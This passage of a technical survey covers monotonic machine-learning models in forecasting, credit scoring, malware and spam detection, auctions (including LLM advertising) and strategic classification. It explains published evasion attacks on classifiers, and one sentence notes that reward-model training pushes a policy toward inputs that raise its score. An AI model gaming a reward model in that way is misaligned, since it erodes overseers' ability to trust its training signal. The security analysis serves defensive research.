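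*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more positive. It reports that most of the models it tested correctly handled nested events, where one outcome includes another, and describes this ability as largely mature. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues still found violations in a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 with web search. For instance, it could give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. They trained a second, smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts together. This cut their violation measure by 82.5%, from 0.0186 to 0.0032, and reduced the forecasts' average squared error by 9.3%. They also tried moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities, which removed every violation but reduced the error by only 2.8%.

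The highest recent violation rates come from questions about evidence. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave models scenarios with increasingly strong evidence in one direction and checked whether their probability estimates moved steadily that way. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversed direction in 27.8% to 33.3% of cases in English. They rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of cases. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training corrects simple probability errors more easily than errors over a sequence of steps. However, the reversal rates are similar for models of very different ability, so some reversals may come from test items with ambiguous evidence.

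A model can also pass every order check and still have incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a gambler could be sure to win by betting against a model's stated probabilities for stock returns. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent of 15 models to 20 cents for the least coherent. It rose when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. A perfectly coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, and Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

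### Whether people understand constrained models better

Advocates of monotonic models often say that people find them easier to understand, but no controlled study appears to have tested this by giving one group a constrained model and another group an unconstrained one. Such a study would have to measure how well people predict the direction of a change separately from how well they predict the output itself, since monotonicity directly helps only with the first.

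The closest evidence, from *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), is discouraging. Participants could edit example texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed, then tried to predict its output for new texts. They did only slightly better than random guessing, and the explanations did not help, even when the model was just a weighted sum of the words in the text. In such a model, each word always pushes the output in the same direction, which is the property a sign constraint guarantees. But when many words push in each direction, knowing the direction of each one isn't enough to predict the output. However, participants were not told in advance that the directions were fixed, and the model had far more inputs than a typical credit model.

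### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't simply say that the applicant's credit score was too low. Neither the act nor the regulation requires credit models to be monotonic, though one rule in the act works like a sign constraint. It lets a statistical scoring system consider age but not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

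Monotonicity makes the stated reasons safer to act on. If a lender names a high balance as a reason and the model is monotonic in the balance, paying some of it off can't lower the score if nothing else changes, though it might in an unconstrained model. But Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the principal reasons, and as the example of the student's grade shows, a decision can have several correct reasons even when the model is monotonic.

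Some lenders want monotonic models even when the law doesn't require them. *Trusted AI*, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, describes the company's approach. The builder gives each input a polarity of +1 if it should raise the score, −1 if it should lower it, or 0 if it may do either. Training then assigns a polarity to each hidden unit. A weight must be positive if it connects units of the same polarity and negative if they have opposite polarities. In FICO's example, a larger payment raises the score through two negative weights in a row, −2.2 and −1.7. An auditor can check such a network by comparing the sign of each weight with the polarities of the two units it connects.

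An applicant can also use monotonicity to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) considers two people who differ only in one favorable feature. If the model gives a worse result to the person with more of that feature, that person has grounds for a challenge. Common explanations may not reveal this violation. LIME, for example, approximates the model near one case with a weighted sum, and the paper shows that the signs of those weights are not enough to establish a violation. A more direct check is to plot how the model's output for one person changes as a single input varies.

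### What these checks leave out

An auditor can confirm that FICO's network follows its polarities, but this doesn't show that the builder chose the right ones. The Alan Turing Institute warns that choosing directions takes considerable expertise and that builders can get them wrong. Even correct directions may not be enough, since the additive credit model that Chen and Ye fitted would pass a test of each input's direction but still rewarded borrowers for paying later. More data may not expose such a mistake, because an additive model can fit every past borrower perfectly and still be wrong about a combination of late payments that none of them had. Chen and Ye add that borrowers would deliberately avoid a combination that the model penalizes too heavily, so the data that could correct the model might never appear.

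These checks also don't cover the feature map. The sufficient reason for the student's A guarantees an A to anyone with 10 on the quiz and 10 on the exam, but it doesn't cover how the teacher arrived at those marks. If a neural network marks the exam, the auditor can't apply the two-corner bound to the network directly, because essays have no natural order with a lowest and a highest essay. The auditor would have to test the marking separately, for example by adding an error to an essay and checking whether the mark rises.

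## When a fixed direction prevents gaming

Spam filters and malware detectors face opponents who study them and adapt. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past a filter by adding words that are common in ordinary email, as Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro recount in *More Is Never Less* (2026). Suppose a filter computes

score = 3 × lottery + 2 × transfer − 1 × meeting − 1 × thanks

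where each word counts as 1 if the message contains it and 0 if not. The filter blocks every message that scores 4 or more. A message with "lottery" and "transfer" scores 5. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "thanks", the score drops to 3 and the message gets through. If the weights may not be negative, "meeting" and "thanks" can at best get a weight of zero, and adding them doesn't help.

This is a defense against a one-sided attack, in which someone who can move the inputs in only one direction tries to change the output. The argument has two premises:

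- The score never falls when inputs rise.
- The attacker can raise inputs but can't lower them.

So the attacker can't lower the score by adding words, however many they add and even if they know every weight. Most other guarantees against attacks cover only small changes, which is little use here because malware authors don't care how much they change a file as long as it still works. But this guarantee helps only if the detector catches the original malicious file, since the attacker has no need to change a file that the detector misses.

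### From files to inputs

Attackers change files, and the feature map turns the files into inputs. Whether an attacker can lower an input therefore depends on which changes to the file are feasible and how the feature map responds to them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) formalizes this by writing P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′. If no such change lowers any input, and the detector is monotonic, then every program it flags stays flagged after the attacker changes it.

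They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitable inputs. The robust detector's own verdict can serve as the only input, because an attacker can't lower it from "malicious" to "harmless". This construction requires a robust detector to begin with, so the converse doesn't help a builder find good inputs, which is the hard part.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined how an attacker could, with little effort, change each of 13 categories of features of Windows programs. They kept eight categories and recoded some of them.

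| Feature | Cheap changes for an attacker | What the builders did |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions the program imports | Add unused ones | Kept; 1 if imported |
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it | Reversed; 1 if missing |
| Packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) | Start using one, or switch to another | Merged into one input; 1 if any packer is present |
| Number of files opened | Open more | Split into yes-or-no inputs, such as "at least 32" |
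| Sequences of calls to Windows functions | Break up a sequence with a useless call | Dropped |
| Internet addresses contacted | Change them | Dropped |

Each row depends on a judgment about attackers that could be wrong. Incer and colleagues assume that malware authors can't get a trusted signature, and they accept only signers who had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and lists several malware families signed with them. If an attacker obtained a signature from a company on the accepted list, the "missing signature" input would fall from 1 to 0, and the score could fall too.

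A feature map can also let an attacker lower a file's score by adding to it. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues constrained MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, and attacked it by appending bytes to malicious files. A few files still evaded detection. MalConv pads short files with a special value to a fixed length of 2.1 million bytes. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Appending anything, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and removed what it had added to the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the padding value contribute nothing to the score.

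Features that measure proportions cause the same problem on a larger scale, because added text can lower them, as it lowered e-rater's error rate. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each character in a program's readable text. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples and counted how many samples resisted all eight. They also measured each detector's AUC without an attack. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

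| Network | Features | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, the constraint made the network less accurate and easier to evade. An attacker without the source code can hardly reduce the values of the 40 hand-picked features, and with these features even the ordinary network resisted every attack. The choice of features therefore explains all the robustness seen in this test. The constraint adds a guarantee against additions that nobody tried, but it lowers AUC by about 21 points.

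Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network to find better inputs. When an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. The network learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted attacks 96.0% of the time and had an AUC of 93.0%, though its guarantee covers only the kinds of changes in its training examples.

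### Detection before and after attack

Fleshman and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model and its weights and can only add content. Besides MalConv, they tested two spam filters and a weighted sum over short byte sequences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the accuracy without an attack, first for the ordinary model and then for the nonnegative one.

| Detector | Successful attacks | Accuracy without attack |
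|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% → 0.6% | 94.1% → 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% → 0% | 95.5% → 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 100% → 0% | 96.5% → 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 100% → 0% | 99.7% → 93.6% |

Adding seven words was enough to get any spam message in the 2006 data past the ordinary model, and four were enough in the 2007 data. The nonnegative models lost accuracy mainly by missing more of the items they were meant to detect. For example, the nonnegative filter for the 2006 data caught 82.0% of spam, down from 99.3% for the ordinary one. This happens because a nonnegative model can't use evidence that a message is harmless, so it can't distinguish an ordinary email that mentions a lottery from a spam message that does.

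*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tested networks on 129,013 Android apps and found a smaller drawback. Nonnegative weights cut the success rate of attacks from 96.7% to 0%. The share of malware missed stayed at 6.29%, but false alarms more than tripled, from 0.21% to 0.75% of harmless apps. That increase matters when nearly all apps are harmless.

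Kouzemtchenko also tried a soft constraint that penalized negative weights in training, hoping to recover some accuracy. The best such network was worse in every respect, with 18.86% of attacks succeeding, 11.15% of malware missed and 1.71% false alarms. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one. Another defense, distillation, trains a second network to imitate the first one's probabilities. Only a few percent of attacks computed against it succeeded, because it made them harder to compute. When Kouzemtchenko reused disguised files made for the unprotected network, 95.3% fooled a distilled one. The proof for nonnegative weights rules out this kind of failure, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the additions.

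Incer and colleagues relied on the argument alone and didn't test their detector against attacks. They compared it with an ordinary detector on programs that appeared after the training data, as in real use. The ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false alarms, and the monotonic one caught 61.9% with 1.0%. The loss of 13 percentage points includes the effect of dropping about half of the features, so the constraint itself may reduce detection by less.

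Much of the loss disappears if a file counts as malware whenever either detector flags it. One such combination caught about 73% of malware with roughly 1% false alarms. The monotonic detector alone accounted for 56 of those percentage points, and easy additions to a file can't undo its detections, but an attacker could still evade detection for the other 17.

Microsoft put monotonic models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing the work by Incer and colleagues. The monotonic models detected less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, but caught some attacks that the ordinary ones missed because the attackers had added harmless-looking features. Microsoft therefore runs both kinds together, and reports that one monotonic model blocks malware on about 200,000 devices a month that no other model would have blocked. Another model combines all the outputs, but the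 combination doesn't automatically have the monotonic models' guarantee, because added content can still lower the ordinary models' scores. In a 2019 competition on evading static malware detectors, which examine files without running them, contestants defeated a nonnegative model.

The argument also applies only when the attacker wants to lower a single score. An image classifier usually gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. An attacker who wants a cat labeled as a potato can make the picture more like a potato, which lowers the probability of "cat" even if the picture looks no less like a cat. Fleshman and colleagues replaced this conversion with a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, which stopped some attacks that aimed for high confidence. They note, however, that stronger attacks defeat this defense.

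### A newer test on Android apps

Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They trained the detectors on the first year of data and updated them every month. Their simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the model and always chose the piece that lowered the score most. None of the five types of attacker evaded a fully monotonic detector.

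Partial constraints gave no protection. When Herzog and colleagues made only the output layer of a standard network nonnegative, the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because additions could lower the values that reached this layer. The constraint also reduced the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 37.5 to 17.5 out of 100. Constraining all layers reduced it to 13.1.

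Their own design, MalSets, loses less, scoring 38.4 with the constraint and 48.1 without it. It treats an app as a collection of short texts, such as the names of the permissions it requests. A network with unrestricted weights converts each text separately into 200 numbers, and MalSets keeps the largest value at each position across the app's texts. Adding texts can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the final weighted sum needs nonnegative weights.

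Some of the remaining loss in accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses every feature. More detailed inputs can therefore reduce the loss in accuracy, but they also give attackers more to exploit if attackers can lower some of those inputs.

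Retraining is a serious alternative to the constraint. In the monthly updates, simulated analysts labeled the 400 apps about which the detector was least certain. When these included disguised malware, retraining on it reduced the strongest attack's success rate against the unconstrained version of MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5%. That version's F1 score under attack was 36.7, close to the monotonic version's 38.4. When attackers kept changing their apps until the detector was confident enough that they weren't selected for labeling, the unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3, while the monotonic version's stayed at 38.4.

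Herzog and colleagues allowed only additions. They acknowledge that real attackers can also remove or disguise code, and that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open problem for this defense.

### Bids in an auction

Monotonicity can prevent gaming in auctions, even though bidders can raise or lower their bids. An auction is truthful if no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid. In 1981, Roger Myerson proved that an allocation rule, which decides who gets the item, can be paired with a payment rule to make the auction truthful if and only if the allocation rule is monotonic, meaning that a higher bid never lowers the bidder's own chance of getting the item.

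Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2020) gives the matching payment for auctions in which a bid of zero wins nothing and costs nothing:

p(v) = v × x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz

Here v is the bid, and x(z) is the chance of winning the item with a bid of z if the other bids stay the same.

Ana and Ben bid for an item that goes to whoever bids more. Ben bids 4, and Ana bids 7, which is what the item is worth to her. Her chance of winning x(z) is 0 for bids below 4 and 1 for bids above 4, so the integral up to 7 is 3. She therefore pays 7 − 3 = 4, which is Ben's bid, and gains 3. Bidding 5 or 100 would change nothing, and bidding less than 4 would lose her the item. If the item were worth only 3 to her, she could win by bidding 5, but she would pay 4 and lose 1.

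Monotonicity isn't enough without the right payments. If the winner paid their own bid, the allocation rule would be the same, but Ana would do better to bid just over 4 than to bid 7.

McGill University lecture notes give an example of a rule that isn't monotonic, in which the item goes to the lower bidder. If Ben bids 4, Ana gets the item when she bids 2 but not when she bids 7. Her payments for these bids are p₂ and p₇.

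- If the item is worth 2 to her, honesty requires 2 − p₂ ≥ −p₇, so p₂ − p₇ can be at most 2.
- If it is worth 7 to her, honesty requires −p₇ ≥ 7 − p₂, so p₂ − p₇ must be at least 7.

No payments satisfy both conditions, so this rule can't be made truthful.

Researchers now apply the lemma to advertising in language model output, where companies bid to influence what a model writes. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, also requires payments to be monotonic, since bidders would otherwise change their bids to get a better result for less money. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), the language model receives the bids along with the user's question, so the model is the allocation rule. A higher bid must then never give an advertiser a worse expected result. Training doesn't guarantee this. For example, a model might respond to a very high bid with text so pushy that fewer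 people click.

Designers have dealt with this in different ways. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) runs a separate auction for each segment of the text, with an allocation that provably rises with the bid. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) constructs a monotonic allocation because a learned one need not be monotonic. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026), which concerns generated images, tests monotonicity in experiments rather than proving it, so its auction is only approximately truthful.

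### People who respond to a scoring rule

A student and a malware author can both raise the inputs, but only the student wants a higher score. Under a monotonic rule, raising an input never lowers the student's score, whether the student does it by studying or by cheating.

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) when a scoring rule can still lead people to spend their effort well. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose each hour of effort has these effects:

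| Activity | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 |

If the test and the homework each count for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of cheating on either one adds 1.5, so students study. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points, so students cheat. Both grading rules are monotonic, but studying adds the most points only if each part counts for less than two thirds of the grade.

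If cheating and copying each gave 5 points an hour, no monotonic rule would work. A student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever students can't replace the desired effort with less effort that gives marks at least as good, some weighted sum with nonnegative weights makes the desired effort worthwhile. So if no such weighted sum works for a given set of features, a more complicated monotonic rule won't work either.

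The teacher needs to know how much each activity raises each mark, and the students need to respond in the way that maximizes their grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about the people being scored, who may not fully know the rule or how their efforts affect the features, and who only want to pass with a reasonably high probability.

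The direction of a relationship in the data doesn't show which efforts are worth rewarding. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) discusses an employer who screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Better programmers contribute more, so a positive weight fits the data, but the same data can fit two explanations. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But if skill leads people to contribute and they learn nothing from it, the rule encourages gaming, which changes the prediction without changing the skill.

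Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. If someone had a method that found a rule encouraging improvement whenever one exists, they could apply it once to each pair of directly related variables to learn which one causes the other. Observational data alone generally can't determine that, so designing good incentives requires causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments.

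A rule doesn't have to use causes directly, however. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the employer rewards only the score. Applicants can also raise the score by memorizing answers. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, whether applicants practice or memorize under this same rule depends entirely on how much effort each takes. If raising the score alone by one point takes 1 unit of effort, and raising both practice and the score by one point takes 0.5, applicants practice and their skill improves. If raising the score alone takes 0.5 and raising both takes 1, they only memorize answers.

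Whether a fixed direction prevents gaming therefore depends on who chooses which way the inputs move. A malware author would like to lower the inputs but can't easily do so without breaking the malware. Where this holds, a monotonic score gives complete protection. Students, however, can move the inputs in the direction that raises their grade, and training against a reward model likewise pushes a policy toward inputs that raise its score. The malware detector has the same weakness when an attacker wants a higher score. Herzog and colleagues warn that someone could add malicious features to harmless apps in the training data, and monotonicity doesn't prevent that.

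## What the constraints cost in accuracy and size

A constraint on direction can make a model less accurate for several reasons. If the true relationship violates the constraint over part of its range, no constrained model can fit it. If the direction is right, a constrained network may still need far more units than an unconstrained one. Even when a constrained network of reasonable size could fit the data, training may not find the right weights.

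### When the direction is wrong

Suppose a drug helps at a moderate dose and harms at a high one. A hospital records recovery rates for the same number of patients at each dose, and requires that its model never predict a lower recovery rate for a higher dose.

| Tablets per day | True recovery rate | Best fit under the constraint | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
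| 2 | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | +20 |

The model can't represent the fall from 80% to 40%, so the fit with the smallest squared error predicts the average, 60%, for both doses. This makes three tablets look as good as two, even though two is the best dose. Any function that never falls must be off by at least 20 points, half the drop, at one of these two doses.

Collecting more data doesn't reduce the constrained model's 20-point error. An unconstrained model that reports the observed rate for each dose typically misses these two rates by 4 or 5 points with 100 patients per dose, and by half a point or less with 10,000. It would do as badly as the constrained model only with about five patients per dose.

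The hospital could leave the dose unconstrained or split it into two inputs, one counting tablets up to two, which may only raise the prediction, and one counting tablets beyond two, which may only lower it. An additive model with these two inputs can fit all four rates exactly, but the builder has to know at what dose the benefit ends.

A correct constraint can improve accuracy when data are scarce. Suppose the true recovery rates at two doses are 50% and 55%, and the hospital has 20 patients for each. About one time in three, the lower dose will look better by chance. If 12 patients recover at the lower dose (60%) and 9 at the higher (45%), the unconstrained model misses both true rates by 10 points. The constrained model averages the observed rates, predicting 52.5% for both doses, and misses each true rate by 2.5 points. When the true rates satisfy the constraint, this averaging never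 increases the total squared error. With 2,000 patients per dose, the lower dose would look better less than one time in a thousand, so the benefit almost disappears. Sartor and colleagues mention data efficiency as an advantage of monotonic networks, but they cite earlier work for it, and their benchmarks don't vary the amount of training data.

### Monotonic functions that need larger networks

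Mikulincer and Reichman's *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* examines how much larger a network must be when its weights can't be negative, assuming the constraints all have the correct direction. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

With only one hidden layer, such networks can't fit some very small datasets. In an example adapted from the proof, a teacher gives one mark to an answer with one claim and one piece of evidence. The teacher gives no marks to a blank answer, an answer with two claims and no evidence, or an answer with two pieces of evidence and no claim. These marks are consistent with a monotonic rule, because each of the two unbalanced answers has more of one element than the balanced answer and less of the other.

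The balanced answer can gain its mark only from units that are on for it and off for the blank answer. For each such unit, the two weights add up to at least the threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least that sum, so the unit is also on for one of the lopsided answers. The lopsided answers together therefore gain at least as much as the balanced one, so at least one of them gets half a mark or more.

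A second hidden layer solves this problem. The first layer can test separately for at least one claim and at least one piece of evidence, and a unit in the second layer can require both. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers, counting the output, are enough to fit any monotonic dataset exactly. For n records with d inputs each, their construction uses dn + 2n units:

- The first layer has dn units, which test whether each input reaches its value in each record.
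- The second layer has n units, each of which is on if every input reaches its value in one particular record.
- The third layer has n units, which put the records in order of their outputs, so that the last layer can add up the steps between them.

For 1,000 records with 13 inputs, that is 15,000 units. Some of this size is unavoidable. Suppose the records are ordered so that each has input values at least as large as those of the record before it, and a higher output. Once a first-layer unit is on, it stays on for all later records, so each step must switch on a new unit, and 1,000 such records need about 1,000 units in the first layer alone. An ordinary threshold network can fit n records using a number of units that grows only as √n, provided the records aren't too close together.

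The gap can be much larger for functions of many inputs. Computer scientists had already found such gaps in logic circuits, which combine yes-or-no inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates. Without NOT gates, a circuit can compute only monotonic functions. For example, suppose the inputs record which workers can do which jobs, and the output is yes if every worker can be assigned a different job they can do. Teaching someone a new job never turns a yes into a no, so this function is monotonic. Ordinary circuits can compute it with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the number of workers. In 1985, Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need more than any polynomial number. Éva Tardos showed in 1988 that the gap is exponential for another monotonic function.

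Mikulincer and Reichman extend Tardos's result to neural networks. A threshold unit with nonnegative weights can be built from a polynomial number of AND and OR gates, so a small nonnegative network for her function would give a small circuit without NOT gates, which Tardos proved can't exist. To extend the function to inputs between 0 and 1, they treat each input as the probability of a yes and use the expected answer as the output. With d inputs, a nonnegative network needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some positive constant α, to stay within ½ of this extended function everywhere. An unconstrained network can approximate it to within any fixed error using polynomially many units.

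It may seem odd that negation helps to compute something that only rises. An example from arithmetic shows how it can. Suppose roads with values a, b and c join three towns, and we want the sum, over every pair of roads, of the product of their values. Any two roads connect all three towns, so this sum covers every way to connect them with as few roads as possible. We can add up ab + ac + bc directly, or compute

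(a + b)(a + c) − a²

which gives the same result by including an unwanted a² and then subtracting it. With three towns this saves nothing. With many towns, the same method (a determinant) takes polynomially many steps, while circuits that only add and multiply need exponentially many. Leslie Valiant had shown in 1980, before Razborov's and Tardos's results on logic circuits, that doing without subtraction can be exponentially costly. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) proves that the gap can be about as wide as possible even for simple circuits with few layers. Without subtraction, the size grows at least like 2 to the power of a constant times n, where n is the number of variables. A similar result from 2021 had only about the fourth root of n in the exponent.

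These results apply to networks with nonnegative weights, not to all monotonic networks. A builder could in principle train a smaller network with weights of both signs and prove afterwards that it is monotonic, but the proof takes extra work. The theorem leaves α unspecified, so it doesn't give a number for a credit model with 28 inputs. The functions in the proofs depend on how a large web of connections fits together, whereas most scoring rules do not.

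### How many layers ReLU networks need

Bakaev and colleagues studied depth instead of size. Imagine a help desk whose backlog changes each day by x, the number of new requests minus the number it can handle. The backlog can't fall below zero, so after day n it is

mₙ = relu(xₙ + mₙ₋₁)

If a backlog starts at zero and cannot fall below it, daily changes of +3, −5 and +2 give backlogs of 3, 0 and 2. A nonnegative ReLU network needs exactly n hidden layers to compute the backlog after n days, so a 30-day month takes 30. An unconstrained network needs at most two, because Brunck and others proved in 2026 that two hidden ReLU layers can compute every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

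A ReLU network whose weights are all nonnegative can't even approximate the largest of n numbers. If its first-layer weights can also be negative, it can compute the largest number, but it needs n − 1 hidden layers, or nine for ten numbers.

Both results require exact outputs and put no limit on width, so the unconstrained two-layer network could be very large. Neither result applies to designs that alternate the ReLU with its reflection, which can approximate any monotonic function with three hidden layers.

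### Trouble in training

A network with nonnegative weights may be hard to train even if it can represent the right function. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights partly cancel, so a unit's total starts out near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. Without that cancellation, a unit that receives 128 values of about 0.5 with weights of about 0.08 has a total of about 5, where the slope is less than 0.01, and the same problem occurs in each further layer.

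Sartor and colleagues measured the effect in untrained networks with 128 units per layer. They computed the average gradient over 20 random starts. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights.

| Monotonic network | Gradient with 4 layers | Gradient with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Nonnegative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
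| Their design, with weights of either sign | 0.010 | 1.259 |

Learning is slow when gradients are very small and unstable when they are very large. A network with ReLUs capped at 6 didn't learn at all because every gradient was zero. On x + cos(x), which rises in waves, the sigmoid version eventually fit the curve but learned much more slowly than the recommended design. The larger version of that design learned almost as fast as an unconstrained network.

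### Benchmarks for monotonic networks

Papers on monotonic networks usually report results on the same few datasets, which come from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* and from Sivaraman and colleagues. Sartor and colleagues report these results for four of them. Higher accuracy and lower squared error are better.

| Monotonic network | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan defaults, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Auto MPG, squared error |
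|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 89 ± 1% | 10.31 ± 1.86 |
| Min-max | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 75 ± 4% | 10.14 ± 1.54 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 86 ± 2% | 13.34 ± 2.42 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 89 ± 0% | 8.37 ± 0.08 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 90 ± 2% | 7.58 ± 1.20 |
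| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 94 ± 1% | 7.34 ± 0.46 |

On the loan data, the networks' accuracies differ by half a percentage point. The differences on heart disease look larger, but that dataset has only about 300 patients. If a fifth of them are in the test set, a single prediction changes accuracy by more than 1.5 points. COMPAS has 6,172 records, and if a fifth of those are in the test set, random sampling of the test set gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The error bars of 0.1 to 0.3 points are too small to include this sampling error.

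The same method can also score very differently in different papers. Polo-Molina and colleagues reran two of the designs with their own data split. On COMPAS, the network by Runje and Shankaranarayana reached 65.3%, compared with 69.2% in the table above. On heart disease, the network by Nolte and colleagues reached 81%, compared with 90% in the table. The 3.9-point gap on COMPAS is more than twice the difference between the best and worst networks in the table's COMPAS column.

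Size explains little of the variation. These are the figures for COMPAS in the paper by Polo-Molina and colleagues:

| Monotonic network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nolte and colleagues | 37 | 68.7% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 2,317 | 65.3% |
| MonoKAN | 4,101 | 69.0% |
| Nonnegative weights | 23,112 | 67.3% |
| Deep lattice | 31,403 | 67.9% |
| Min-max | 42,000 | 67.8% |

A network with 37 parameters comes within 0.3 points of the best result on this task, so the task can hardly show whether a constraint limits what larger networks can do. On the loan data, networks with 577 to 29,949 parameters all scored between 64.9% and 65.3%.

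The datasets are also alike. All are tables of named quantities with constraints on only a few inputs: 4 of 13 for COMPAS, 5 of 28 for the loans, and 8 of about 280 for a fifth dataset, on blog comments. About 97% of the inputs in the blog dataset are unconstrained, so a network trained on it has little accuracy to lose.

### Comparisons with free networks

Neither of these tables includes an unconstrained neural network, so they show which monotonic design does best but not how monotonicity affects accuracy. Polo-Molina and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained networks on a dataset of 488 job candidates, using two psychometric test scores to predict whether a candidate suited the job. Accuracy on new candidates was 85% whether neither, one or both scores were constrained. The unconstrained networks rated some candidates lower for a better test score.

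Tan ran a larger comparison on artificial data, with 50,000 training histories of 24 past exposures each, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower used. Tan tested five rules for the true risk, all of which ensured that risk never fell when an exposure rose. For each rule, Tan compared a constrained network with the better of two unconstrained ones by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random bad case above a random good one. The differences ranged from −0.0004 to +0.0023, so the constraint had almost no effect on accuracy. The unconstrained networks' scores moved in the wrong direction in about 40% of the test pairs, although an algorithm had chosen some of those pairs to provoke errors. Enlarging one of the unconstrained networks to about 200,000 parameters gave it no meaningful advantage.

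The test was easy for the constrained network, which had been designed for rules like these. A second monotonic network with a more generic structure scored 0.831 on one rule and 0.730 on another, while the better unconstrained network scored 0.840 and 0.752. The constraint was equally correct for both monotonic networks, so the second one's lower scores came from its design. In a simpler monotonic model, replacing the ReLU with an S-shaped activation raised AUC by up to 0.0096, which suggests how much convexity can lower AUC in practice.

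Tan argues that, for lenders who need a monotonic score anyway, learned monotonic summaries should be compared with hand-made ones rather than with unconstrained networks. These lenders can already feed hand-made summaries, such as the average exposure over six months, into decision trees with monotonicity constraints. With plenty of data, the two kinds of summary did about equally well unless the hand-made ones weighted recent exposures very differently from the true rule, which lowered their AUC by up to 0.019.

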